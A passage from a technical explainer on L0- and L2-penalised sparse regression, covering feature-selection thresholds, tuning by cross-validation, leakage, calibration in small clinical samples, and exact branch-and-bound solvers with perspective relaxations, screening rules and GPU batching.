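$$\frac{c^2}{2} - \frac{c^2}{2(1+2\lambda_2)} + \lambda_0.$$

Keeping the feature pays off when the middle term is larger than $\lambda_0$. The rule is therefore to keep the feature if

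$$|c| > \sqrt{2\lambda_0(1+2\lambda_2)}, \qquad\text{with weight}\qquad \beta = \frac{c}{1+2\lambda_2},$$

and otherwise to drop it. The lasso follows a different rule: it moves every $c$ towards zero by $\lambda_1$ and stops at zero. Here are the weights for three features with correlations of 3, 1.5 and 0.5:

| Penalty | $c = 3$ | $c = 1.5$ | $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
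| L0 alone ($\lambda_0 = 0.5$) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| L2 alone ($\lambda_2 = 0.25$) | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| L0 and L2 together | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lasso ($\lambda_1 = 1$) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The L0 penalty only selects features and the L2 penalty only shrinks weights, but the lasso does both with a single parameter. A lasso penalty large enough to drop the weakest feature therefore takes at least 0.5 off the other two weights, and one large enough to drop the middle feature as well halves the largest weight.

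The L0 and L2 penalties interact slightly. Adding the ridge penalty raises the threshold for keeping a feature from 1 to 1.22, so a feature with a correlation of 1.1 would be kept under L0 alone but dropped under both. The L0 penalty also rules out small weights, whereas lasso weights grow smoothly from zero. With both penalties, a feature just below the threshold gets a weight of 0 and one just above it gets 0.82, so a few extra cases can add or remove a feature.

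Real features are correlated, and logistic regression has no such formula, but the rule can still be used as a step in an algorithm. Dedieu, Hazimeh and Mazumder (2020), in *Learning Sparse Classifiers*, apply a version of it with all three penalties to one weight at a time, cycling through the features until the support stops changing. This heuristic is fast, and they also use it to give an exact solver a good starting point.

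To carry these values over to an objective that averages the full squared error over cases, multiply them by $2/n$.

### Why selection needs shrinkage

Suppose that none of 100 uncorrelated features is related to the outcome, and that the noise has variance $\tau^2$. Fitting five features chosen in advance adds $5\tau^2$ to the expected squared error summed over cases, which is the $\tau^2 k/n$ per case from the previous section. Fitting the five features most strongly correlated with the outcome adds about $27\tau^2$, because the search selects the features that best fit the noise. Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu (2017) point out in *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* that when there is no signal, the best subset gives the worst predictions of any least-squares model of its size. An exact solver does not prevent this, because it searches more thoroughly than any heuristic.

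Setting $\lambda_2 = 0.25$ shrinks every weight to two thirds of its size, which reduces the added error to four ninths of its previous value, or about $12\tau^2$.

If a feature does matter, shrinkage also costs something. For a feature with true weight $b$, multiplying the estimate by $s$ gives an expected squared error of

$$s^2\tau^2 + (1-s)^2 b^2,$$

which is lowest at $s = b^2/(b^2+\tau^2)$, or equivalently $\lambda_2 = \tau^2/(2b^2)$. If the true weight is three times the noise standard deviation, the best choice is to shrink the estimate by 10%. If the two are equal, it is to halve it. This calculation leaves out selection, which makes the estimates of the surviving features too large on average and so strengthens the case for shrinking them. Ridge therefore matters most for weak signals, which are common in medicine and criminal justice.

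Mazumder and colleagues tested this on genetic data from 72 leukaemia patients. They kept 2,000 features and simulated an outcome that depended on ten of them, with twice as much signal as noise. Selection alone predicted best with three features and overfitted from the fourth onwards. When they added an L1 penalty to the limit on features, the best model had eight features and a lower error. They used a heuristic for this test, so it is unknown how far the selected sets of features were from optimal. When noise was low in other simulations, the best amount of shrinkage was close to zero.

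Clinical data show the same pattern. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* compares methods on small samples modelled on a study of 128 men with penile cancer, 25 of whom had the event of interest. Backward elimination, which starts with every feature and removes the least useful ones, overfitted about as badly as regression with no penalty. Most of the shrinkage methods were well calibrated, although ridge seemed to shrink too much. A model with few features can therefore still give untrustworthy probabilities.

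### Correlated features and separated classes

Ridge also stabilises the weights of overlapping features. Take two unit-length features whose correlation with each other is 0.95, and whose inner products with the outcome are 2 and 1.7. Least squares gives them weights of 3.95 and −2.05. The second feature goes up with the outcome, so a doctor would reasonably ask why this risk factor lowers the score. The negative weight is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the 1.7 were 1.9, the weights would be 2 and 0. With $\lambda_2 = 0.25$, the weights are 1.03 and 0.48 in the original case and 0.89 and 0.70 in the altered one.

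The L0 penalty, by contrast, can remove one feature of such a pair entirely. At $\lambda_0 = 0.5$ the solver would keep only the feature with the correlation of 2, with or without the ridge penalty. The resulting model is simpler, but the choice between two nearly identical features may depend on a few cases, and the ridge penalty does not fix this.

In logistic regression, ridge also prevents a worse failure, in which weights grow without limit. Suppose that in a small dataset, every patient with an earlier stroke had another one, and nobody else did. Statisticians call this perfect separation. If the model has no intercept and a single feature for earlier stroke, coded as +1 or −1 with weight $w$, the average loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$. This is 0.31 at $w = 1$, 0.007 at $w = 5$ and 0.00005 at $w = 10$. The loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so there is no best weight, and the predicted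 risks approach 0% and 100%. The L0 penalty can't prevent this, because it is the same for a weight of 1,000 as for a weight of 1. Even a small ridge penalty of $\lambda_2 = 0.01$, added to the average loss, gives a best weight of 2.82, with predicted risks of 6% and 94%.

Separation is a particular danger when the outcome is rare and there are many candidate features, because a search through thousands of supports is more likely to find one that splits the sample perfectly, often by luck. This is a good reason to include some ridge penalty in any sparse logistic model. The penalty usually shortens the solving time as well.

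### A penalty or a budget

A developer can control the number of features with the penalty $\lambda_0$ or the hard limit $k$. Deza and Atamtürk (2022), in *Safe Screening for Logistic Regression with ℓ0–ℓ2 Regularization*, formulate logistic regression both ways, each with a ridge term. The two versions are not equivalent, because the hard limit can select sets of features that no value of $\lambda_0$ can.

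Suppose the most informative features are a pair that work only together, like the ones that defeat stepwise selection. The second column below gives the lowest average loss at each model size, and the others add $\lambda_0$ for each feature:

| Features | Lowest loss | $\lambda_0 = 0.15$ | $\lambda_0 = 0.05$ | $\lambda_0 = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
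| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | **0.50** | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.53 | **0.41** |

No value of $\lambda_0$ selects the one-feature model, because it beats the empty model only if $\lambda_0$ is below 0.02 and the two-feature model only if $\lambda_0$ is above 0.18. A budget of $k = 1$ does select it. A budget can also find any model that a penalty selects, since that model is the best of its size.

For squared loss, *Relationship between the optimal solutions of least squares regularized with L0-norm* shows that a series of critical values divides the possible penalties into intervals. Within each interval, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the budget problem for one $k$. At a critical value, the solutions for two sizes tie. Depending on the dataset, some sizes may have no interval. Most small changes to $\lambda_0$ therefore leave the solutions unchanged, but a tiny change across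 a critical value can add several features at once.

A third version finds the fewest features that keep the error within a set limit. *On optimal solutions of the constrained ℓ0 regularization and its penalty problem* (Zhang and Li, 2016) shows that with noisy data this version may share no solution with the penalised one, whatever the penalty. In the table, for example, the smallest model with a loss of at most 0.59 has one feature, but no penalty selects a one-feature model.

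The gaps matter more to a developer who must deliver a form with exactly four lines than to one who only wants good predictions. Dedieu and colleagues suggest running the faster penalised method over a range of $\lambda_0$, then filling in any missing model sizes with a separate heuristic that starts from the nearest smaller model.

A limit on the number of features is also much easier to explain than a penalty. A hospital can ask for at most five features, but few doctors could judge whether a penalty of 0.05 per feature is reasonable. However, adding a feature never worsens the fit to the training data, so with only a limit, the solver will normally use all five features even if the fifth is worthless. It seems best to treat the users' limit as a maximum and use the data to choose the number of features within it.

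### A tuning procedure

The usual way to let the data decide is cross-validation. The developer splits the cases into, say, ten groups called folds, fits the model on nine of them, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats this until each fold has had its turn. A single split is cheaper but depends more on which cases happen to land in the held-out part. For a budget $k$ and a ridge penalty $\lambda_2$, a sensible procedure is:

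1. Set aside a test set before looking at any relationship between the features and the outcome.
2. Fix a grid of settings. $k$ can run from 1 to the most features that users will accept. $\lambda_2$ should run from almost nothing to a value that flattens the weights, with each value a constant multiple of the last. Mazumder and colleagues tried 100 strengths of shrinkage for each $k$ up to 15.
3. For every setting and every fold, redo the whole fit on the other folds. This includes filling in missing values, scaling the features and choosing the support.
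4. Find the setting with the lowest average error, then choose the smallest $k$ whose error is close to it.
5. Refit at the chosen setting on all the training data, and measure performance once on the test set.

"Close" in the fourth step often means within one standard error of the minimum, where the standard error comes from the variation between folds. Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025) tested this rule on 13 datasets with numerical outcomes in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*. It cut the typical model from about seven features to about four and raised the error on new cases by 4.6%. A stricter rule, which keeps the smallest model that a statistical test can't distinguish from the best, got down to 3.5 features but raised the error by 20.6%. For a points table that people fill in by hand, removing three lines may well be worth a 4.6% increase in error. That choice should still be deliberate,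 because the rule doesn't account for the harm an error does to a patient.

Exact solvers make the third step slow. *Efficient Cross-Validation for Sparse Linear Regression* (2023) gives the example of a dataset with 500 cases and 100 features. Ten folds and budgets from 1 to 50 require 500 solutions, which could take 250 hours with a 30-minute limit on each. Ten budgets combined with five ridge penalties would also require 500. Developers therefore often tune with a heuristic and use the exact solver only for the final fit, as Mazumder and colleagues did in their main simulations. The certificate then applies only to the chosen $k$ and $\lambda_2$.

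Another shortcut is to set $\lambda_0$ by formula. If the loss is the squared error divided by the noise variance, the penalty per feature is 2 under the Akaike criterion (AIC), $\log n$ under the Bayesian criterion (BIC), and $2\log p$ under the risk inflation criterion (RIC). *Efficient Regularized Regression for Variable Selection with L0 Penalty* (2014) recommends these formulas as a way to avoid cross-validation.

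AIC, BIC and RIC are far from equivalent. With 1,000 cases and 100 uncorrelated features, a feature needs a correlation of 1.4 noise standard deviations to be kept by AIC, 2.6 by BIC and 3.0 by RIC. If all 100 features were worthless, AIC would keep about 16 of them on average, BIC would keep about one, and RIC would keep about one in every four datasets. AIC is therefore a poor choice for selecting a short model from a long list of features.

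### Leakage and optimistic scores

The most damaging mistake is to choose the features on all the data and cross-validate only the weights. With 50 patients and 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome, the best-looking feature will typically have a Pearson correlation of about 0.46 with the outcome, and so seem to explain a fifth of its variance. If the developer picks it using all 50 patients, it will also look good in each held-out fold, because the held-out patients' data were used to pick it. If the developer instead selects features using only the training patients for each fold, the chosen feature will be useless for predicting the held-out patients' outcomes. Information also leaks between folds when one patient's records are split across them.

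Even when cross-validation is done properly, it tends to underestimate the error of the setting it selects. The estimate for any one setting is roughly right, but the lowest of many estimates is low partly by chance. Cory-Wright and Gómez cite an experiment on random labels, where no classifier can do better than 50% error. The best of 100,000 candidates had an average cross-validated error of 16.8%. In their own tests of sparse regression, the bias was smaller, and the selected setting's cross-validated error was 12.3% below its error on new cases.

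This is why the procedure needs an untouched test set. When there are too few cases to set some aside, a developer can use nested cross-validation, which holds out each fold in turn, repeats the entire tuning process on the remaining cases, and scores the result on the held-out fold. Cory-Wright and Gómez used a nested method that also favours settings whose predictions change little when a fold is removed. Its estimates were 5.8% too high instead of 12.3% too low, and its models had 5.6% less error on new cases. The reduction in error was largest, at 10.7%, on datasets with more features than cases. The method took about 18 times as long as ordinary cross-validation.

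### Units that change the support

With an L0 penalty alone, the units of a feature don't matter: if the numbers get ten times smaller, the weight gets ten times larger and the charge stays the same. A ridge penalty breaks this, because it charges for the size of the weight. If a feature's values are multiplied by $a$, the threshold on its original correlation becomes

$$|c| > \sqrt{2\lambda_0\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda_2}{a^2}\right)}.$$

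Suppose the feature with a correlation of 3 in the first example is age, and someone records it in decades instead of years, so that $a = 0.1$. With the same penalties, the threshold rises from 1.22 to 7.1, and the strongest of the three features drops out of the model even though the patients are the same. The certificate would be valid in both cases, since each support is optimal for its own version of the data.

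Scaling every feature to the same spread avoids this, but it weakens the L2 penalty on rare yes-or-no features. If 1% of patients have some condition, the 0-or-1 feature for it has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A weight of 2 on the original feature adds $4\lambda_2$ to the penalty without scaling and only $0.04\lambda_2$ with it. Scaling therefore lets rare conditions have large weights, which might be right for a serious diagnosis and wrong for a data-entry quirk. Developers should report which option they chose along with the penalties, and check whether the other option selects the same features.

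### Penalties that won't hold still

People often use penalties because they have little data, which is when the right penalty is hardest to find. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, began with a seven-feature model of blood pressure, fitted to 262 patients. They estimated how much to shrink the weights by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model to many datasets drawn at random, with replacement, from the original. The best estimate was to multiply the weights by 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With a random 50 of the patients, the estimate was 0.78 and the interval ran from 0.43 to 1.21, too wide to show whether to more than halve the weights or to enlarge them. For ten patients, the two ends of that interval gave predictions more than 10 mmHg apart.

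They then simulated a yes-or-no outcome with 20 features, 15 of them pure noise, and tuned ridge, the lasso and a mixture of the two by cross-validation on 500 datasets of each size. They judged the results by the calibration slope, which they got by regressing the outcomes of new cases on the model's scores. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. With 100 cases, the slopes of some methods ranged from about 0 to 5, while with large samples they mostly fell between 0.8 and 1.2. Penalties helped on average, but a developer has only one dataset and can't tell whether it is one of those that produce a poor slope.

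Riley and colleagues did not test L0 penalties, but there is no obvious reason why $\lambda_2$ would be easier to tune in a sparse model. Feature selection also adds another source of instability. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* reviews earlier bootstrap studies and warns that feature selection is highly unstable in small samples.

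Later guidance starts with having enough data. Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, use a formula for the number of cases needed to keep the expected shrinkage factor at $S$ or above, usually 0.9:

$$n = \frac{p}{(S-1)\,\log\left(1 - R^2/S\right)}.$$

Here $R^2$ is the Cox–Snell version, which measures fit for yes-or-no outcomes and has a maximum below 1. For an outcome that affects 20% of patients, a cautious guess for $R^2$ is 0.095, which means about 900 patients are needed for 10 features and about 9,000 for 100. The $p$ in the formula counts every candidate feature, including those the solver leaves out, so a five-feature score chosen from 100 candidates needs the sample size for 100 features. The formula is only a rough guide here because, as *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical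 data* notes, such guidelines were not designed for methods that select features or shrink coefficients.

In simulations by Martin and colleagues, every method had an average calibration slope close to 1 at the recommended minimum sample sizes. Penalised models overfitted less on average than unpenalised ones, but even at these sizes their performance varied more from one dataset to the next. Martin and colleagues still advise developers to use penalties, and to bootstrap the whole tuning process to see how much the penalties and the performance vary.

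For a sparse model, the same check should also record $k$ and the support. If $k$ varies between three and nine across the resamples, the data do not determine how many features to use, and the developer should cut the list of candidates using outside knowledge, fix $k$ in advance or collect more cases. *Efficient Regularized Regression for Variable Selection with L0 Penalty* offers a safeguard for $\lambda_0$ that needs less computation. It uses the larger of the penalty that minimises the cross-validated error and the smallest penalty at which every fold selects the same number of features.

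## Solving the selection problem to proven optimality

An exact solver has to show that no other support gives a better objective, without fitting all of them. A problem with three cases and three candidate features is small enough to follow by hand. Each list gives a variable's values in the three cases:

$$x_1=(1,0,0),\quad x_2=(0,1,0),\quad x_3=(0.6,\,0.6,\,0.529),\quad y=(1,1,0).$$

The model has no intercept and may use up to two features ($k=2$), chosen to minimise squared error. Stepwise selection picks $x_3$ first, because $x_3$ alone reduces the error to 0.56, while $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone leaves it at 1. Adding $x_1$ or $x_2$ then reduces the error to 0.4375, and selection stops because the model has two features. It misses the best pair, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which together predict $y$ perfectly.

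Branch and bound starts with 0.4375 as the score to beat and splits the possible models into groups. It needs a lower bound on the error in each group. One simple bound is the error from fitting all the features that the group has not excluded, ignoring the budget. Every model in the group uses only features from this set, so none can have a smaller error.

1. Exclude $x_1$. The best fit with $x_2$ and $x_3$ has an error of 0.4375, so no model in this group beats the stepwise model. Discard the group.
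2. Include $x_1$ and exclude $x_2$. The best fit with $x_1$ and $x_3$ also has an error of 0.4375. Discard this group too.
3. Include both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The budget is now spent, so the group holds one model, and its error is 0.

Every other model is in a discarded group, so this one is the best. The search saved no work here, since there were only three pairs to try. With 100 features and a budget of 10, though, a single regression can be enough to discard every model that excludes one particular feature, which removes 15.6 trillion of the 17.3 trillion supports.

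This bound fails when there are many features. Once a group has as many independent features as cases, least squares can fit the data perfectly, so the bound is zero and the solver cannot discard anything. The R package leaps relies on this kind of bound. In *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015), Bertsimas, King and Mazumder put the package's practical limit at about 30 features and note that it needs more cases than features.

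### On-off switches and how to relax them

A better bound has to take account of the charge or the budget for using features. Modern solvers do this by giving each feature a switch $z_j$, which is 1 if the model may use the feature and 0 if not. Writing $L(\beta)$ for the loss, the problem becomes a mixed-integer program:

$$\min_{\beta,\,z}\; L(\beta) + \lambda_0\sum_j z_j + \lambda_2\sum_j \beta_j^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\beta_j|\le M z_j,\;\; z_j\in\{0,1\}.$$

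The constraint forces a weight to zero when its switch is off. When the switch is on, the weight can be anything up to $M$, which should be larger than any weight in the best model. A budget of $k$ features replaces the $\lambda_0$ term with the constraint $\sum_j z_j \le k$.

To get a lower bound, the solver lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem, known as the big-M form, is convex and so fairly easy to solve, and its optimum can't be higher than the true one. But it can be much lower, because a fractional switch adds only that fraction of $\lambda_0$ to the objective. With $M=10$, a weight of 1 needs a switch value of only 0.1, so the feature adds $0.1\lambda_0$ instead of $\lambda_0$.

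The perspective form replaces $\beta_j^2$ with $\beta_j^2/z_j$, counted as zero when both $\beta_j$ and $z_j$ are zero and as infinite when only $z_j$ is. With the switch fully on or fully off, nothing changes. In between, dividing by $z_j$ raises the ridge charge, so the relaxed problem can no longer save money by barely opening a switch. The cheapest setting is $z_j = |\beta_j|\sqrt{\lambda_2/\lambda_0}$, or 1 if that is larger than 1, and the feature's total charge is then

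$$\begin{cases} 2\sqrt{\lambda_0\lambda_2}\,|\beta_j| & \text{if } |\beta_j|\le\sqrt{\lambda_0/\lambda_2},\\[2pt] \lambda_0+\lambda_2\beta_j^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For weights above $\sqrt{\lambda_0/\lambda_2}$ this is exactly what the original problem charges. Here are the charges with the penalties from the previous section ($\lambda_0=0.5$, $\lambda_2=0.25$):

| Weight | True charge | Big-M, $M=10$ | Big-M, $M=2$ | Perspective |
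|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The closer the relaxed charges are to the true ones, the higher the lower bound, and the sooner the solver can discard a group.

The table also suggests why a larger ridge penalty makes problems easier. If $\lambda_2$ were 0.01, the true penalty for a weight of 1 would be 0.51, but the perspective form would give only 0.14. With no ridge penalty, it would give zero. Lucas, Meng and Mazumder (2026), in *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models*, measured the effect on simulated data with 3,000 cases and 30,000 features. They first found the ridge penalty that brought the weights closest to their true values. An existing solver called L0BnB took 329 seconds at 0.3 times that penalty, 3.4 seconds at three times, and 1.1 seconds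 at ten times. Raising $\lambda_2$ just to get a certificate would be a mistake, however, because the certificate would be for a model that shrinks its weights too much.

When the data require a small $\lambda_2$, a tight $M$ can recover some of the lost strength. *Sparse Regression at Scale* (Hazimeh, Mazumder and Saab, 2020), which introduced L0BnB, combines the perspective form with the limit $M$. If $M$ is below $\sqrt{\lambda_0/\lambda_2}$, the combined charge is $(\lambda_0/M+\lambda_2M)|\beta_j|$. In the example with $\lambda_2=0.01$, setting $M=2$ raises the charge for a weight of 1 from 0.14 to 0.27. In the paper's experiments, a tight but valid $M$ made the same solver more than 90 times faster than it was without $M$.

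### When M is too small

If $M$ is too small, it rules out the best model before the search begins, and the proof of optimality no longer applies to the original problem. In the three-feature example, the best model has weights of 1 and 1. With $M=0.3$, the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ has an error of 0.98 at best, while $x_3$ with either of the others reaches 0.968. The solver would return the wrong pair and report a gap of zero, because that pair is optimal among models whose weights are at most 0.3.

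Bertsimas and colleagues give a safe way to choose $M$ for squared loss when there are more cases than features. Their method starts with the error of any known model. For each feature, it finds the largest and smallest weights possible in any model with no greater error, however many features that model uses. The best sparse model's weights must lie within these ranges. A ridge penalty gives a cruder limit that works for any number of features. If a known model has objective $V$, the best model's ridge penalty can't exceed $V$, so none of its weights can exceed $\sqrt{V/\lambda_2}$ in absolute value. For $V=0.2$ and $\lambda_2=0.01$, that gives $M=4.5$.

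To choose $M$, people often multiply the largest weight in a heuristic solution by a safety factor. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest factors such as 1.1, 1.5 or 2, and Lucas and colleagues use 1.5. This usually gives a reasonable value but doesn't prove that $M$ is large enough. A weight exactly at $M$ is a clear warning that it may be too small, but finding no such weight is only mildly reassuring, because the true best model might use two overlapping features with large opposite weights, and the limit could have made that pair fit poorly. The alternatives are to use the perspective form without $M$, which is valid whenever $\lambda_2$ is positive, or to give a commercial solver the constraint that $\beta_j$ and $1-z_j$ can't both be non-zero.

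### A lower bound from any list of numbers

Solvers may have to handle millions of relaxations, so they rarely solve one exactly and instead use iterative methods that stop when the answer is close enough. An approximate solution has a higher objective than the relaxation's true minimum, so its objective is not a valid lower bound. A solver that used it as one could discard the group containing the best model. Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026) describe this risk in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs*.

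Weak duality fixes this. For squared loss, the argument begins with the fact that $\tfrac12(a-r)^2$ is never negative, so $\tfrac12a^2 \ge ra-\tfrac12r^2$ for any two numbers. Let $a$ be the error $y_i-s_i$ on case $i$, choose any number $r_i$ for that case, and add up the cases. With $q_j=\sum_i r_ix_{ij}$ and no intercept,

$$\tfrac12\sum_i(y_i-s_i)^2 \;\ge\; \sum_i r_iy_i-\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2-\sum_j q_j\beta_j .$$

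The right-hand side is linear in the weights, so each feature can now be handled separately. Feature $j$ contributes $\lambda_0z_j+\lambda_2\beta_j^2/z_j-q_j\beta_j$. The weight that makes this smallest is $q_jz_j/(2\lambda_2)$, which leaves $z_j\,(\lambda_0-q_j^2/(4\lambda_2))$. That is lowest at $z_j=0$ if the bracket is positive and at $z_j=1$ if it is negative. Every sparse model therefore has an objective of at least

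$$\sum_i r_iy_i-\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2-\sum_j\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{q_j^2}{4\lambda_2}-\lambda_0\right).$$

This lower bound is valid for any $r$, but a bad choice makes it too low to be useful. Within a group, an excluded feature drops out of the last sum, and an included feature contributes $q_j^2/(4\lambda_2)-\lambda_0$ even when that is negative.

To see it work, take the three-feature example again, but replace the budget with penalties of $\lambda_0=0.1$ and $\lambda_2=0.05$ and use half the squared error as the loss. The model with $x_1$ and $x_2$ has weights of 0.909 and an objective of 0.291. Three choices of $r$ prove that it is the best:

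| Group | $r$ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ excluded | (0.49, 0.14, −0.45) | 0.399 |
| $x_1$ included, $x_2$ excluded | (0.14, 0.49, −0.45) | 0.401 |
| Both included | (1/11, 1/11, 0) | 0.291 |

A reader can check these bounds with a calculator, without knowing how the numbers were found. Before any branching, by comparison, $r=(0.14, 0.14, -0.06)$ gives a bound of 0.259 for all models together, which leaves a gap of 11%.

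Good values of $r$ are easy to find, because the errors $y_i-s_i$ of an approximate solution work well. As that solution improves, the bound rises towards the exact minimum of the relaxation. The argument relies on the curve $\tfrac12a^2$ lying above its tangent at $r$. Logistic loss is also convex and lies above its tangents, so the same argument applies in outline. With a budget instead of a penalty, the last sum becomes the sum of the $k$ largest values of $q_j^2/(4\lambda_2)$.

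### Removing features before the search

The same bound can rule out individual features before any branching. Deza and Atamtürk, whose two versions of sparse logistic regression appeared in the previous section, developed a screening rule for them. Solve the perspective relaxation once, and call its optimum $V_{\text{rel}}$. Let $V$ be the objective of any sparse model already found. For each feature, compute

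$$\delta_j=\frac{q_j^2}{4\lambda_2},\qquad q_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{y_i\,x_{ij}}{1+e^{y_is_i}},$$

where the scores $s_i$ come from the relaxed solution. ($q_j$ measures how fast the average loss would fall if the weight of feature $j$ increased.) Then

- feature $j$ is in no optimal model if $V_{\text{rel}}+\lambda_0-\delta_j>V$;
- feature $j$ is in every optimal model if $V_{\text{rel}}-\lambda_0+\delta_j>V$.

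If $\delta_j$ is below $\lambda_0$, feature $j$ contributes nothing to the dual bound, because the bound is lower with the feature left out. Forcing it into the model raises the bound by $\lambda_0-\delta_j$. If the raised bound is above $V$, every model with that feature is worse than one already found, so the solver can delete its column. The reverse argument gives the rule for keeping a feature. With a budget of $k$ features, forcing in a feature whose $\delta$ is not among the $k$ largest displaces the one with the $k$th largest, so the bound rises by the difference between their $\delta$ values.

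Suppose $V=0.200$, $V_{\text{rel}}=0.195$ and $\lambda_0=0.01$. The rule removes every feature with $\delta_j$ below 0.005 and fixes every feature above 0.015, leaving only those in between for the search. If $V_{\text{rel}}$ were 0.199, only features between 0.009 and 0.011 would be left. If $V_{\text{rel}}$ were 12% below $V$, $V-V_{\text{rel}}$ would be 0.024, which is more than $\lambda_0$, so the rule could not remove any features.

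Deza and Atamtürk found roughly this contrast. On simulated data with independent features, the perspective relaxation was on average 0.03% below the true optimum for the penalised problem, while the big-M relaxation was 12% below it. With a budget, the figures were 0.04% and 18%. Screening made the complete solution an average of 4.3 times faster with a penalty and 8.1 times faster with a budget.

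On three real datasets with 10,000 to 28,467 features, screening removed 98% of the features on average. It reduced the number of runs that failed to finish in 12 hours from 7 of 18 to one, and made the runs that finished both ways 13.8 times faster on average. On a genomic dataset with 107 cases and 22,883 features, screening left at most a few dozen features to search.

These gaps are small partly because the shrinkage was heavy. In the simulations, $\lambda_2$ ranged from 0.56 to 1, with the loss averaged over observations. At $\lambda_2=0.56$, the perfectly separating feature from the previous section, coded +1 or −1, would have a weight of only 0.37, and the model would predict risks of 41% and 59% for outcomes it could predict with certainty. The average gap of the penalised problem rose from 0.01% to 0.04% as $\lambda_2$ fell from 1 to 0.56. A developer whose cross-validation picks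 a light ridge penalty should expect a wider gap and fewer deletions.

The rule extends earlier work on squared loss. In *Safe Screening Rules for ℓ0-Regression*, Atamtürk and Gómez (2020) could fix 76% of the switches on average, and some problems that had taken hours then took less than 10 seconds. They point out that screening helps much more here than with the lasso, because every switch it fixes halves the number of supports left. It also adds almost no computation, since the solver has to solve the first relaxation and find a starting model anyway.

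### From 30 features to millions

Bertsimas and colleagues argued that best subset selection had become practical beyond about 30 features, which most statisticians had for decades considered the limit. General-purpose software for mixed-integer programs had become about 580,000 times faster between 1991 and 2013 on the same hardware, and computers about 320,000 times faster, for a combined factor of nearly 200 billion. They gave the problem to Gurobi, a commercial solver, along with a good starting model from a fast heuristic. Gurobi proved optimality in minutes for problems with thousands of cases and hundreds of features. With 50 or 100 cases and 1,000 or 2,000 features, it found near-optimal models in minutes but took hours to prove how close to optimal they were.

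In their run on a diabetes dataset with 350 cases and 64 features, the solver found the best model within a few seconds when limited to six or seven features. It then took another 10 to 20 minutes to prove that no other model within the limit was better.

*Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) came with an R package, bestsubset, that let other researchers conveniently solve the problem with Gurobi. Specialised methods handled more features, around 100,000, but according to Hazimeh and colleagues they needed many cases, a large ridge penalty and weakly correlated features. On typical problems with 10,000 features, the methods that relied on commercial solvers could not finish in two hours.

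L0BnB doesn't need a commercial solver. It handles squared loss with L0 and L2 penalties, and most of its speed comes from reusing work. When it splits a group of candidate models in two, one half must include a particular feature and the other must exclude it. Nothing else changes, so the solution for the whole group is a good starting point for each half. L0BnB also updates only the few weights likely to be non-zero and checks the rest afterwards. Hazimeh and colleagues used it to solve problems with up to 8.3 million features, and in some settings it was 5,000 times faster than earlier exact methods.

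However, the number of features is a poor measure of difficulty. When Lucas and colleagues tested L0BnB on simulated data with only 30,000 features and as much noise as signal, it failed to finish in four hours. A search that must examine millions of groups is slow even if each takes a fraction of a second.

### Searching thousands of groups at once

In 2026 researchers began to run the search itself on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do the same calculation on many numbers at once. Liu, Lodi and Shafiee had already used a GPU to calculate the lower bound faster, but their solver, OKGLM, still handled one group at a time. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) describes a method that processes up to tens of thousands of groups together. The ordinary processor keeps track of which groups remain, while the GPU calculates their bounds, searches each for good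 models, and selects the next feature to split on. The method works for linear and logistic regression with a budget.

They compared it with OKGLM and two commercial solvers, Gurobi and MOSEK, with a limit of three hours per run. The table gives the time to a complete proof or, where there was none, the remaining gap:

| Problem | Cases | Features | $k$ | Liu and Lodi | OKGLM | MOSEK | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
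| Santander, linear | 4,459 | 4,735 | 10 | 52 s | 3,901 s | 0.52% | 100% |
| DOROTHEA, logistic | 2,300 | 89,989 | 45 | 2,198 s | 0.06% | out of memory | 0.17% |
| Simulated, logistic | 16,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 101 s | 7,790 s | out of memory | 33% |
| Simulated, logistic | 500 | 500 | 10 | 4,348 s | 70% | 6.7% | 28% |

Santander is a dataset of bank customers, and DOROTHEA describes molecules tested as possible drugs. On DOROTHEA with a budget of five features, OKGLM was faster, at 19 seconds against 34, because the search involved just 11 groups and batching offered no benefit. Gurobi also finished this problem, in about 14 minutes.

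The new method proved optimality on every problem in the study. The comparison partly reflects hardware, since the commercial solvers ran on eight processor cores without a GPU. OKGLM's large gaps are also partly due to a setting that stops some of its bound calculations early. Still, the DOROTHEA result exceeds the limit described in the opening section, where exact logistic regression had reached only hundreds of features by 2025.

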